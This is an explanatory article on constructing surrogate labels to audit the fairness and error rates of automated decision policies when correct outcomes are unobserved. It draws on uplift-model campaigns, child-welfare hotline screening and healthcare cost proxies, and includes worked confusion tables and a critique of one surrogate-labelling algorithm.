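# Surrogate labels for auditing automated decisions when the correct answer cannot be observed

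## What an audit measures and why it needs correct labels

A surrogate label is a value an auditor constructs to stand in for a correct answer that nobody can observe. Auditors use these labels to estimate how often an automated system decides wrongly, and for whom, when the records do not show the correct decision.

Suppose a coffee chain uses a model to choose which tenth of its customers will receive a discount. The chain can calculate whether the campaign was profitable, but Kadıoğlu and Michalský (2024), in *Fairness Evaluation for Uplift Modeling in the Absence of Ground Truth*, point out that even a successful campaign does not show whether each customer got the right treatment. Someone who received the discount and bought coffee might have bought it anyway, and someone who received nothing and stayed away might have come in for a discount. The chain cannot both give a customer the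 discount and withhold it, so it never obtains a full list of the people who should have received one. The same problem arises, with higher stakes, when a hospital enrols only some patients in a support programme.

A decision policy is the rule that picks the customers or patients. It often consists of a model that scores each case and a threshold that turns the score into a decision, such as approve or refuse. An audit examines how often those decisions were wrong and whether the errors fall more heavily on some groups than on others. For this, the auditor needs the ideal label, which is the fact about a case that would settle whether the decision was right. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) writes it as Y* and gives the example of a care programme for high-risk patients, where a policy can err by enrolling a healthy person or by failing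 to enrol a very sick one. For the coffee chain, Y* is 1 if the offer would have brought in a worthwhile purchase that would not otherwise have happened, and 0 if not. When Y* is missing, the auditor uses a surrogate label in the calculation instead.

### The confusion table

Suppose the auditor has the ideal labels. In this invented example, a support programme considers 200 people, 100 in group A and 100 in group B, and the policy offers places to 85 of the 200.

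| | Offered a place | Not offered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, would benefit (Y* = 1) | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Group A, would not benefit (Y* = 0) | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Group B, would benefit (Y* = 1) | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Group B, would not benefit (Y* = 0) | 15 | 60 | 75 |

This is a confusion table, which sorts cases by what the policy decided and by what was true. The true positive rate is the share of truly positive cases that the policy marks positive, which is 40/50 = 0.80 in group A and 20/25 = 0.80 in group B. The false positive rate is the share of truly negative cases that the policy marks positive, which is 10/50 = 0.20 in group A and 15/75 = 0.20 in group B. Precision is the share of cases marked positive that are truly positive, which here means the share of people who got a place who would benefit. It differs between the groups, at 40/50 = 0.80 in group A and 20/35 = 0.57 in group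 B.

The policy identifies need equally well in both groups, but a place given in group B is much more likely to go to someone who gains nothing from it. This is because the groups have different base rates, meaning the share of people who are truly positive, with 50% in group A and 25% in group B. When base rates differ, a policy with equal true and false positive rates will usually have unequal precision. An auditor therefore has to say which kind of error matters before calling a policy fair.

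Without Y*, the auditor cannot tell the table's rows apart and can see only that the policy offered places to 50 people in group A and 35 in group B.

### Which fairness metrics need labels

Most of the standard metrics compare one of these rates between groups. Kadıoğlu and Michalský sort six of them by whether they need labels. The table below gives five, with their values in the invented example.

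| Metric | What it compares | Needs labels? | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Difference in selection rates | No | 0.50 − 0.35 = 0.15 |
| Disparate impact | Ratio of selection rates | No | 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70 |
| Equal opportunity | Difference in true positive rates | Yes | 0.80 − 0.80 = 0 |
| Predictive equality | Difference in false positive rates | Yes | 0.20 − 0.20 = 0 |
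| Average odds | Mean of the two differences above | Yes | 0 |

The sixth, the difference in false negative rates, is equal opportunity with the sign reversed and adds no information. Average odds can be near zero even when the groups differ, because gaps in opposite directions cancel. In one of the coffee campaigns that Kadıoğlu and Michalský analysed, older customers had a false positive rate 0.021 higher than younger ones and a true positive rate 0.026 lower, so average odds was −0.003.

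Equal opportunity depends only on the truly positive cases. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) shows formally that changing the decision for a case with a negative label does not change the metric. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) runs its equal opportunity test only on cases with a positive label. Both papers study auditors who have difficulty learning what the model does, and both take the labels as given, but for many real decisions the labels are harder to get than information about the model's behavior.

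### What selection rates leave open

Audits that use only selection rates are common, partly because of a rule from the EEOC, the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law. The *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (EEOC, 1978) generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. This four-fifths rule is only a guide, since a smaller gap can still count as evidence if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it is based on small numbers.

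The invented programme fails the rule, with a ratio of 0.70, even though its true and false positive rates are the same for both groups. The whole gap in selection rates comes from the base rates. A group's selection rate equals b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR, where b is the base rate and TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. If both groups share the same TPR and FPR, the gap in selection rates is the gap in base rates multiplied by (TPR − FPR), here 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.15. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) proves that a policy with equal error rates can have equal selection rates only if the base rates are also equal or its true positive rate equals its false positive rate. In the second case, its decisions carry no information about who is truly positive.

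Now keep every decision as it was and change only the hidden labels in group B.

| Group B, different ideal labels | Offered a place | Not offered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would benefit (Y* = 1) | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Would not benefit (Y* = 0) | 5 | 45 | 50 |

The selection rates are still 0.50 and 0.35, and the ratio is still 0.70. But the true positive rate in group B has fallen to 0.60 against 0.80 in group A, so the policy passes over 20 of the 50 people in group B who would benefit, compared with 10 of 50 in group A. An auditor with only the decisions cannot tell this policy from the earlier one, although the earlier gap tracks a difference in need and this one comes from missing people who need the programme. (Whether a difference in need justifies a difference in places is a further question, especially if past unfairness produced it. Labels do not answer that.)

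Equal selection rates can also mislead. Suppose the programme judged group A as before but tossed a coin for everyone in group B. It would select about half of each group and easily pass the four-fifths rule, but it would miss about half of the people in group B who would benefit.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires a bias audit of automated hiring tools within a year of their use. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) says the audit must calculate at least selection rates, scoring rates, median scores and impact ratios, which compare selection rates between groups. An auditor can calculate all of these without labels. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) gives this as the likely reason regulators chose them, since a firm can then compute impact ratios on a live system. The same paper warns that equal ratios do not confirm that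 a model evaluates qualifications accurately.

Under American law, the ratio alone has never settled whether a procedure is discriminatory. Chien, Zink and Chen (2025), in *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination*, criticize machine learning papers for giving the four-fifths rule far more weight than the legal doctrine of disparate impact does. Under the 1978 guidelines, an employer can defend a procedure that has an adverse impact by validating it, and one accepted way is to show with data that the procedure predicts important elements of job performance. The employer needs labels for job performance to do this, even though the ratio can be computed without them.

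The guidelines may not last. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel called them unconstitutional in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) and argued that an employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. The EEOC has been preparing to rescind its validation framework. According to the National Law Review, the agency's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. The opinion lowers the employer's burden of proof, but it also calls for claimants to identify an equally effective alternative that causes less disparity. Showing equal effectiveness would probably require some measure of who performed well.

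The coffee campaigns show that the two kinds of metric can give very different results on real data. Kadıoğlu and Michalský used a public Starbucks dataset of 17,000 customers and ten campaigns, and built surrogate labels by re-scoring each customer after the campaign. In the first campaign, the policy selected high-income customers at 2.71 times the rate of others, and women at 1.86 times the rate of men. Every metric that used the surrogate labels fell within the range the researchers had set as acceptable, and they took this as a reason to be more confident in the policy.

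That reassurance is weaker than it looks. The researchers accepted any difference between −0.2 and 0.2, a band they traced to the four-fifths rule, but that rule concerns the ratio of selection rates, not differences in error rates. A campaign that reaches only a tenth of its customers will rarely produce a gap of 20 percentage points. The income figures imply selection rates of roughly 15.5% and 5.7%, and the 9.8-point difference is well within the band. Measured with the surrogate labels, the false positive rate was 12.7 points higher for high-income customers, more than the share of all customers who received an offer. An auditor could reasonably have flagged that gap even before asking whether the surrogate labels were right.

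### Potential outcomes

The ideal label for an offer or a treatment depends on what would happen if the person received it and what would happen if they did not. Statisticians call these the potential outcomes and write them as Y(1) and Y(0), respectively.

| Customer | Spending with the offer, Y(1) | Spending without the offer, Y(0) | Better decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | $17.15 | No offer |
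| 2 | $31.78 | $19.92 | Offer, if the extra $11.86 covers its cost |

An ordinary dataset would record only one of the two outcomes in each row, either with the offer or without it. Here both are filled in because each promotion ran for only a few days, so Kadıoğlu and Michalský could treat a customer's spending on the remaining days of the month as the outcome without an offer, after scaling both periods to 30 days. This only approximates the true outcome, because a customer who puts off a purchase until the discount arrives spends less on the other days than they would have with no promotion.

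If the outcome is whether the person buys, the two potential outcomes divide people into four types. Marketers call those who buy either way "sure things", those who never buy "lost causes", those who buy only without the offer "do-not-disturbs", and those who buy only with it "persuadables". Only persuadables have Y* = 1. The auditor can determine some labels from the records, because a customer who got the offer and did not buy cannot be a persuadable, and neither can one who bought without it. But those who got the offer and bought may be persuadables or sure things, and those who got no offer and did not buy may be persuadables or lost causes. All persuadables are in these two mixed groups, so the auditor cannot count the positives, and that count is the denominator of the true positive rate.

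Some decisions depend on only one potential outcome. A lender wants to know whether an applicant would repay if approved, not what the applicant would do without the loan. The lender eventually learns this outcome for approved applicants but not for refused ones.

### Other things called surrogates and proxies

In clinical trials, a surrogate endpoint is a measurement, such as blood pressure, that researchers use in place of a slower or rarer outcome, such as stroke, to judge whether a treatment works. Researchers use it to estimate the treatment's average effect, whereas an auditor needs a surrogate label to put individual cases in the right row of the confusion table, or at least to misplace them at rates the auditor can estimate.

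A surrogate loss function is a smooth formula that a training procedure minimises because the raw count of errors is hard to minimise directly. It is useful even when nothing is missing from the data.

Proxies for race or sex are easier to confuse with surrogate labels, because both are used in fairness audits to fill gaps in the data. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) explains that an audit needs labels such as race or sex to identify the groups whose error rates it compares. An auditor who guesses race from surnames and addresses may put people in the wrong group. A wrong surrogate label leaves a person in the correct group but misstates whether they would benefit. Chien and colleagues, who examined 15 American civil enforcement actions over algorithmic discrimination, list missing group information as a separate research problem. A proxy outcome,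 by contrast, is a kind of surrogate label. It is a recorded outcome, such as the cost of a patient's healthcare, that an auditor uses in place of something nobody recorded, such as the patient's need for care.

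## Defining the ideal label and finding out why it is missing

Before choosing a surrogate label, an auditor has to write down what it will stand in for. An audit that copies the target the model's developers used tests how well the model predicts a convenient variable, which may not be what the decision was for. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, interviewed 15 data scientists in education and healthcare, who described making do with whatever data they had. They cared about validity, meaning whether the target captured the concept they had in mind, but they traded it against cost, simplicity and how well a model could predict the target. One used a fixed minimum score for predictive performance to decide whether a project went ahead, while standards for validity were more flexible. Another suggested predicting whether applicants' college grades would average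 above 3.0, because other admissions teams had done so.

### Writing the label as a precise sentence

Child protection hotlines in the United States receive reports of possible abuse and neglect. For each report, a call worker decides whether to screen it in, which opens an investigation, or to screen it out. Some agencies give these workers a risk score from a predictive model, such as the one that Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied in a large US county. The aim is to find children at "high risk", but that phrase is too vague to audit. A usable version might read:

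> Y* = 1 if the child named in the report would suffer abuse or neglect within six months of the call, supposing the hotline screened the report out. A panel of child protection specialists would judge whether this happened, using the state's legal definition.

This sentence specifies whose outcome counts, under which decision, over what period and who would judge it. Changing any of these can change which cases are positive. A two-year period, for example, would include more children whose neglect builds up slowly.

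It is easy to define the ideal label without stating which decision it assumes. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes policies that hand out interventions from policies that grant opportunities. An agency deciding whether to intervene wants to know what would happen if it did nothing, so the hotline's label assumes no investigation. For an opportunity, such as a loan or pre-trial release, the label assumes that the person receives it.

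"Would benefit" is a different label from "high risk" because it depends on both potential outcomes. Under "would benefit", Y* is 1 only if the child would come to harm without an investigation and would be safe with one. A child in serious danger whom an investigation would not help is therefore positive under "high risk" but negative under "would benefit". *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) explains that hotlines look for the riskiest cases because the agency must respond whenever it significantly suspects danger. Other programmes may prefer the people most likely to respond to help.

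Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, recommend writing the target twice. The theoretical estimand is the quantity that matters for the decision, here the child's risk of harm if the hotline screens the report out. The empirical estimand is a quantity that an analyst can calculate from records. For the hotline, it could be the rate at which screened-out children with the same recorded characteristics were reported again within six months, written E[Y | X, D = 0]. Moving from the first to the second takes three assumptions:

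- A new report (a re-referral) is a reasonable proxy for harm.
- Once the analyst accounts for the recorded characteristics, the screening decision is unrelated to what would have happened without an investigation (conditional ignorability).
- Every kind of report had some chance of being screened out (overlap).

Their experiment suggests that analysts should not expect a language model to choose the right target when the request is vague. They asked 11 language models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write code for predicting outcomes in child welfare, healthcare and employment. When the request did not explain how past decisions had affected the outcomes, none of the older models' child welfare or healthcare responses estimated the outcome without intervention. The newest models, from September 2026, did so in 23% of child welfare responses and 2% of healthcare responses. In another 57% of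 their child welfare responses, the problem was mentioned in the text but not fixed in the code. When the request explained in ordinary language what the intervention did and how the predictions would be used, the newest models chose a suitable procedure in 1,345 of 1,350 responses.

### What separates the label from the records

After writing the sentence, the auditor can ask why the records do not contain the answer. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues provide a causal diagram for this, in which arrows show what influences what. It has five main elements.

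| Element | Meaning | Hotline example |
|---|---|---|
| X | Covariates, the recorded facts available to the model | Earlier reports about the family |
| Z | Information that only humans saw | What the caller said and how they said it |
| D | The past decision | Screened in or out |
| Y | The recorded outcome | Re-referral within six months |
| Y* | The ideal label | Harm within six months if screened out |

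Arrows run from X and Z to D, because call workers use both the file and the phone call. Another arrow runs from D to the outcomes, because an investigation can change what happens to the child and what the agency records. Y is connected to Y* only as an imperfect measurement of it. The links between the outcomes and X or Z can run in either direction. For instance, an undiagnosed disease may have caused the symptoms already in a patient's file.

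Guerdan, Wu and colleagues use "target variable bias" to mean systematic differences between the outcome people care about and the label in the data, and they identify five sources of it.

Outcome measurement error occurs when the observed label Y differs systematically from the ideal label Y*. For example, a neglected child may never be reported to the hotline again, and a hostile neighbour may repeatedly report a safe family.

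Intervention effects arise because the decision changes the outcome. If an investigation leads to services that protect a child, the record shows no re-referral, even though the child would have come to harm without those services. An audit against the recorded outcome would count the correct warning as a false positive. Coston, Mishler and colleagues point out that a model that correctly estimates risk without intervention therefore looks worst on the cases where intervention worked.

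Selective labels occur when an outcome exists only after one of the possible decisions. For example, an agency can place a child in foster care only after screening the report in, so screened-out cases have no comparable placement record.

Selection bias means that the cases with usable outcomes differ from the rest. For example, call workers are more likely to screen in a report when the alleged perpetrator has a history of abuse, so screened-out cases are not a representative sample of all reports.

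Confounding occurs when something missing from the data influences both the decision and the outcome. For example, a caller's account might lead a worker to correctly suspect serious danger, but the file doesn't record what the caller said. Two families with identical files may then face very different risks, and adjusting for what is in the files will not remove the difference.

### When the decision does not affect the answer

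All five problems can affect a decision-dependent label, where the decision influences the outcome. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues argue that only measurement error affects a decision-independent label, such as the nutritional content of a meal or whether an online comment is toxic. Removing a comment, for example, does not change whether it was toxic.

This division is useful but slightly too simple. Whether a tax return was fraudulent does not depend on whether the tax office later inspected it, but the office usually learns the answer only for the returns it inspects. Similarly, a hospital may detect a disease only in the patients it tests. In both cases the decision does not change Y* but determines whether anyone records it. An auditor should therefore ask separately whether the decision could have changed the fact and whether it could have changed the record.

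### The measurement model

Every surrogate label comes from a rule for turning recorded information into an estimate of Y*. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues call this rule a measurement model and write it as

Ŷ* = F_m[X, Z_r, D, Y].

Ŷ* is the surrogate label, and F_m is the rule. Z_r is information that the analyst has while building the model but that the model cannot use in practice, such as a protected characteristic. The simplest rule uses Y alone as the label. Another uses the human decision wherever experts would consistently agree, and the recorded outcome everywhere else.

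An ordinary predictive model learns its rule from examples with known answers. Nobody can learn F_m that way because Y* is missing from every example, so the analyst has to assume how Y* relates to the records. High accuracy on held-out data does not test that assumption, since the held-out labels come from the same rule. Many researchers make the assumption without examining it. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues reviewed 72 experiments on human decisions with algorithmic help. In 66 of them, researchers treated the recorded outcome as the target, gave humans and models the same information, and ignored any effect of decisions on outcomes.

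Sometimes the recorded outcome measures the right concept with errors, like a test that misses some infections. In other cases it measures a different concept, which is called a proxy-construct mismatch. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of models that predict re-arrest when the concern is reoffending. Arrest rates differ by race even for some crimes that racial groups commit at similar rates. Better record-keeping would not solve the problem, because even a flawless database of arrests would reflect police activity as well as crime.

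Foster care placement is a harder case. Coston, Kawakami and colleagues describe a defence of using placement as a proxy for harm to children, based on a finding that a model's placement risk scores also identified children at higher risk of hospital treatment for injuries. This is evidence that placement and harm are related. But according to *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker*, a worker's opinion of risk may in some cases account for most of the variation in whether an agency removes a child. To that extent, a model audited against placement scores well by agreeing with caseworkers, even when they are wrong.

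*A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening* (Chouldechova, Benavides-Prado and colleagues, 2018) describes an "oracle test" that helps expose such problems. The auditor imagines a model that predicts the recorded outcome perfectly and asks what concerns would remain. A perfect predictor of re-referral would still overlook mistreated children whom nobody reports again. It would also give low scores to children who were safe only because the agency investigated. Both failures must come from the label, because the imagined model makes no prediction errors.

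### Matching the reason to a route

The reason a label is missing largely determines how an auditor can replace it. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues sort existing methods by the bias each one addresses and the assumption it needs. The table below covers the same problems from the auditor's point of view and adds outcomes that arrive too late and questions of judgement.

| Why Y* is missing | Construction route | Key assumption | Data required |
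|---|---|---|---|
| The other decision was not taken | Estimate the missing potential outcome from similar cases that received the other decision | No unrecorded factor affected both decision and outcome, and similar cases received each decision | Decisions, outcomes and the facts known before each decision, or a randomised trial |
| Only approved cases have outcomes | Infer the outcomes of refused cases from approved ones, or compare lenient and strict decision makers | Recorded facts explain who was approved, or cases reached lenient and strict decision makers as if at random | Outcomes for approved cases, files for all cases and, for the comparison, who decided each one |
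| The target is a latent construct, such as need or merit | Use a proxy outcome, or combine several | The proxy tracks the construct in the same way for every group; when combining, the proxies' errors are usually assumed to be independent | One or more recorded outcomes, and ideally some cases with a better measure |
| The outcome arrives too late | Predict it from early outcomes | The link between early and late outcomes in older cases still holds under the policy being audited | Older cases with both early and late outcomes, and recent cases with early ones |
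| The answer is a matter of judgement | Ask reviewers to label cases under a written standard | The reviewers apply the standard consistently and have the authority or expertise to judge | Full case files and several independent ratings for at least some cases |

The data cannot fully confirm any of these assumptions, but some are easier to make plausible than others. For example, assigning programme places by lottery makes the assumption about unrecorded factors far more credible than adjusting for a long list of covariates does.

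### Two reasons at once

Many decisions fall into more than one row. Suppose a hospital wants to offer extra support to patients who would have high medical need without it, and an auditor plans to use healthcare cost as a proxy for need. Need is a latent construct, and the outcome without support is also missing for patients already in the programme.

The two problems interact. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) re-analysed a synthetic version of records from 48,784 patients, designed to preserve the statistical patterns of a real dataset. It compared high cost with a high number of active chronic conditions, its reference for need. The table restates the paper's error rates as sensitivity, the share of high-need patients whom cost labels correctly, and specificity, the share of other patients whom cost labels correctly.

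| Patients | Number | Sensitivity of cost | Specificity of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not enrolled | 48,332 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Enrolled | 452 | 0.87 | 0.36 |
| All | 48,784 | 0.62 | 0.63 |

Enrolled patients receive closer supervision, which can raise their costs even when their health is no worse. This would explain the pattern, but the hospital did not enrol patients at random, so unrecorded differences between the groups could also contribute. The average for all patients hides the problem because about 99% of them were not enrolled.

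If 50 of 100 enrolled patients truly have high need, the cost-based label would classify about 76 of the 100 as high need at the enrolled group's rates (0.87 × 50 + 0.64 × 50). An auditor using the rates for all patients would expect only about 50. Correcting the cost data with those overall rates would therefore greatly overestimate need among the patients the programme had chosen.

The auditor therefore has to deal with both problems, using error rates that match the decision named in the label. One approach is to estimate what each patient would have cost without enrolment, then convert that cost into need using error rates from patients who were not enrolled.

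Guerdan, Coston and colleagues tested correcting for both past decisions and proxy errors in a simulation where they knew every true outcome. Their models predicted the outcome without intervention, and the proxy missed 40% of positive cases but made no other errors. A model that accounted for past decisions but not the proxy's errors was 51% accurate. One trained on the true outcomes, but without accounting for past decisions, reached 62%. Correcting for both gave 74%, close to the 77% from training on the ideal labels.

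However, when the proxy got 20% of both positive and negative cases wrong, accounting for past decisions alone gave 75%, slightly better than correcting for both. The combined method also did worse when the researchers had to estimate the proxy's error rates, falling from 74% to 69% in the first setting. It also assumes that, under a given decision, the proxy is equally reliable for everyone, which Guerdan, Coston and colleagues acknowledge can be unreasonable for healthcare costs.

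### When stakeholders disagree about the target

Some disagreements about a label are about evidence, and an auditor can investigate them. For example, two people may agree that a hotline should prevent serious harm but disagree about whether re-referrals or hospital records track that harm better. Other disagreements are about what the service is for, such as whether the hotline should give more weight to immediate danger or to long-term neglect, and data cannot settle them.

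Organisations often leave such questions open. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes research on US housing vouchers which found that priority rules combined local ties, health needs and ideas about who deserves help, and were not based on any single outcome. Even an apparently technical target can involve a choice, since a lender must decide how many months of missed payments count as a default.

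These choices affect who gets selected and can disadvantage whole groups. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) discusses a company that wants a system to find "good employees" in a city where poorer people live farther from the centre and have longer journeys to work. If the company defines a good employee as one who is rarely late, the system will tend to rate poorer people lower. In *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (2023), Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues held the number of available places fixed in a healthcare dataset and found that switching between reasonable targets could change more individual decisions than switching between almost equally accurate models of one target.

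*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) argues that choosing objectives is a political responsibility. On this view, the analyst sets out the options and their consequences, and the stakeholder chooses. This division of labour is sensible for building a system, but an audit needs an extra safeguard because the organisation under audit is also a stakeholder and could choose the definition that makes its policy look best. Coston, Kawakami and colleagues include frontline workers and affected communities among the people whose values matter.

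The auditor can ask each side to write its label as a full sentence before seeing any results, and then run the audit once for each defensible version. In the invented support programme from the previous section, suppose one side defines benefit as fewer hospital stays and the other as being able to live independently, and these definitions produce the two sets of labels given earlier for group B. With group A's labels unchanged, the gap in true positive rates is zero under the first definition and 20 percentage points under the second. The auditor should report both figures, because averaging the labels into a single index would settle the dispute through the choice of weights, without anyone having to defend that choice.

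## Estimating what would have happened under the other decision

An auditor who defines the ideal label as "would benefit" needs to know each person's outcome under both decisions, but the records hold only one. Companies that send out offers often use models to predict both outcomes, and Kadıoğlu and Michalský used such models to produce surrogate labels. Their method is simple enough to check by hand, and doing so shows that the labels can badly distort an audit even when every prediction is accurate.

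### Uplift models

An uplift model estimates how much an intervention would change a person's chance of a good outcome, such as a purchase. In the most common version, an analyst trains a treatment model on people who received the intervention and a control model on people who did not. The predicted uplift is the treatment model's prediction for a person minus the control model's. Another version uses a single model with an extra input for whether the person received the intervention, and the analyst compares its predictions with that input on and off. A third version directly predicts which of the four response types each person belongs to.

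| Response type | Outcome without the offer, Y(0) | Outcome with the offer, Y(1) | Effect of the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuadable | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Sure thing | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Lost cause | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Do-not-disturb | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The first two versions estimate the share of persuadables among people with the same recorded characteristics, minus the share of do-not-disturbs. They do not estimate which people are persuadables. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a drug that helps 80% of one group of patients and harms the other 20%. In a second group, it helps 60% and leaves the rest unaffected. The average effect is 60 percentage points in both groups.

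### The surrogate ground truth algorithm

Suppose a company can afford to send an offer to K% of its customers. The algorithm, which Kadıoğlu and Michalský call surrogate ground truth generation, works as follows.

1. Before the campaign, calculate every customer's predicted uplift, rank the customers and send the offer to the top K%.
2. Run the campaign and record each customer's outcome.
3. Update the customers' characteristics and score everyone again. Customers who received the offer score their observed outcome minus the control model's prediction. Customers who did not receive it score the treatment model's prediction minus their observed outcome.
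4. Rank everyone by the new scores. The top K% get the surrogate label "should have been treated", and the rest get the opposite label.

The auditor then compares the two lists as if the second were the truth. Kadıoğlu and Michalský reason that one half of each score contains no error, because it is an observed outcome, and that only the other half depends on a model. They assume that the models rank customers consistently before and after the campaign.

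### The Starbucks test

The researchers could test the labels because they could approximate both outcomes for each customer from the Starbucks data. Their oracle was a hypothetical best campaign that used both outcomes to choose the more profitable option for every customer. For each of ten campaigns, they trained the models on about 7,500 observations from earlier months and tested them on about 2,500 from a later month.

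The table shows profits when the policy and the surrogate list each covered 10% of customers. "Gap closed" is how much of the gap between the uplift policy's profit and the oracle's an alternative would recover. The last column, which is not in the paper, applies the same calculation to a company that sends no offers.

| Campaign | No offers | Uplift policy | Surrogate list | Oracle | Gap closed by surrogate list | Gap closed by no offers |
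|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $7,581 | $6,847 | $7,778 | $7,942 | 85% | 67% |
| 2 | $7,536 | $7,273 | $8,323 | $12,020 | 22% | 6% |
| 3 | $7,796 | $7,415 | $8,261 | $9,526 | 40% | 18% |
| 4 | $10,259 | $9,693 | $10,541 | $11,254 | 54% | 36% |
| 5 | $8,738 | $8,257 | $9,097 | $10,924 | 32% | 18% |
| 6 | $8,065 | $7,443 | $9,141 | $13,345 | 29% | 11% |
| 7 | $8,927 | $8,297 | $9,401 | $10,375 | 53% | 30% |
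| 8 | $8,662 | $8,697 | $9,077 | $11,126 | 16% | −1% |
| 9 | $9,488 | $6,709 | $10,089 | $12,262 | 61% | 50% |
| 10 | $9,096 | $7,925 | $9,943 | $11,795 | 52% | 30% |

The surrogate list closed 44% of the gap on average, with a range of 16% to 85%. But the uplift policy was a weak starting point. It beat sending no offers in only one campaign, the eighth, and by just $35. Sending no offers would have closed about 26% of the gap on average. Measured from the no-offer profit instead, the surrogate list achieved about 27% of the oracle's possible gain.

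The average share of the gap closed rose with the budget, from 26% when the lists covered 5% of customers to 54% at 15% and 65% at 20%. Figures for individual campaigns ranged from 4% to 94%. Part of the increase probably comes from the policy getting worse, since a weak model with a larger budget sends more unprofitable offers and leaves more to recover.

Profit is also an indirect test of labels. The surrogate ranking uses purchase data that was unavailable to the original policy, so it should earn more than a forecast. Kadıoğlu and Michalský did not report how often a customer's surrogate label agreed with the oracle's choice, either overall or by group.

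They then computed fairness metrics for campaign 1, where the surrogate list had closed the most of the gap, and campaign 8, where it had closed the least. A positive difference or a ratio above 1 means a higher rate for older customers, women or people with high incomes.

| Metric | Campaign 1: age | Gender | Income | Campaign 8: age | Gender | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in selection rates | 0.021 | 0.066 | 0.098 | −0.006 | −0.027 | −0.040 |
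| Ratio of selection rates | 1.228 | 1.859 | 2.708 | 0.942 | 0.752 | 0.661 |
| Difference in true positive rates | −0.026 | 0.008 | −0.022 | −0.020 | 0.013 | −0.035 |
| Difference in false positive rates | 0.021 | 0.073 | 0.127 | −0.007 | −0.036 | −0.045 |
| Average odds | −0.003 | 0.040 | 0.052 | −0.014 | −0.011 | −0.040 |

Campaign 8 favoured men and people with lower incomes, the reverse of campaign 1. In both campaigns, the differences in false positive rates resemble the differences in selection rates. This is expected because about 90% of customers have a negative surrogate label, which makes the false positive rate close to the selection rate.

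The researchers never compared these metrics with the ones the oracle's labels would have given, although they had the oracle's choices for the same customers and note that an auditor could treat the oracle as the truth. Their tables contain only the metrics that need no labels and the ones based on surrogate labels. The experiment therefore does not show whether surrogate labels lead to correct conclusions about fairness.

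### Auditing a policy with no skill

A simple way to test a set of labels is to audit a policy known to be useless. Suppose a policy treats 100 of 1,000 identical people at random. Suppose also that 25% of people respond if treated and 20% if not, and that both models predict these rates perfectly.

| Person | Number | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Treated, responded | 25 | 1 − 0.20 = 0.80 |
| Untreated, did not respond | 720 | 0.25 − 0 = 0.25 |
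| Treated, did not respond | 75 | 0 − 0.20 = −0.20 |
| Untreated, responded | 180 | 0.25 − 1 = −0.75 |

The top 100 are the 25 treated people who responded and 75 of the untreated people who did not. Measured against these labels, the policy has a true positive rate of 25/100 = 25% and a false positive rate of 75/900 = 8.3%. Both should be about 10%, because the policy picks people at random and so reaches a tenth of the persuadables and a tenth of everyone else. The audit makes the policy look three times as likely to pick someone who should have been treated as someone who should not.

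The error arises because the label depends on which treatment the person received. A sure thing scores 0.80 if treated and −0.75 if not, so the same person moves from the top of the list to the bottom. A lost cause scores −0.20 if treated and 0.25 if not. Neither person would benefit from treatment, so both should have a negative label whether or not they were treated. A treated sure thing also gets the same score as a treated persuadable, because the only information available to the algorithm is that both bought something.

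The distortion can also run the other way. If the response rates were 60% and 55%, treated responders would score 0.45 and untreated non-responders 0.60. There would be 405 untreated non-responders, enough to fill all 100 places, so the same random policy would have a true positive rate of zero.

This matters for fairness because groups often have different response rates. Suppose there are 1,000 people in each of two groups, and the policy picks 160 people at random from group A and 40 from group B for treatment. It then reaches 16% of the persuadables in A and 4% in B. If both groups have response rates of 25% with treatment and 20% without, the surrogate labels give true positive rates of about 36% for A and 11% for B, which doubles the gap between the groups. If group A's rates are 60% and 55% instead, the surrogate list consists of 10 treated people from B and 190 untreated people from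 A. The audit then reports a true positive rate of 0% in A and 100% in B, and an auditor would conclude that the policy favours B when it actually favours A.

### Reused models and lists of equal length

These examples assume perfect predictions. In practice, the predictions come from the models that the auditor is meant to check. Suppose the treatment model wrongly predicts that older customers rarely respond to offers, so the policy doesn't send them any. After the campaign, an older customer who received no offer and bought nothing gets the treatment model's low prediction as a score. That customer therefore ranks near the bottom of the second list too, and the audit counts the mistake as a correct decision.

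Kadıoğlu and Michalský present reusing the models as a practical advantage because nobody has to train new ones, and they accept that the labels depend on how good the models are. Training separate models on other data would weaken this feedback, but it would not fix the error in the random policy's audit, where the models were already perfect.

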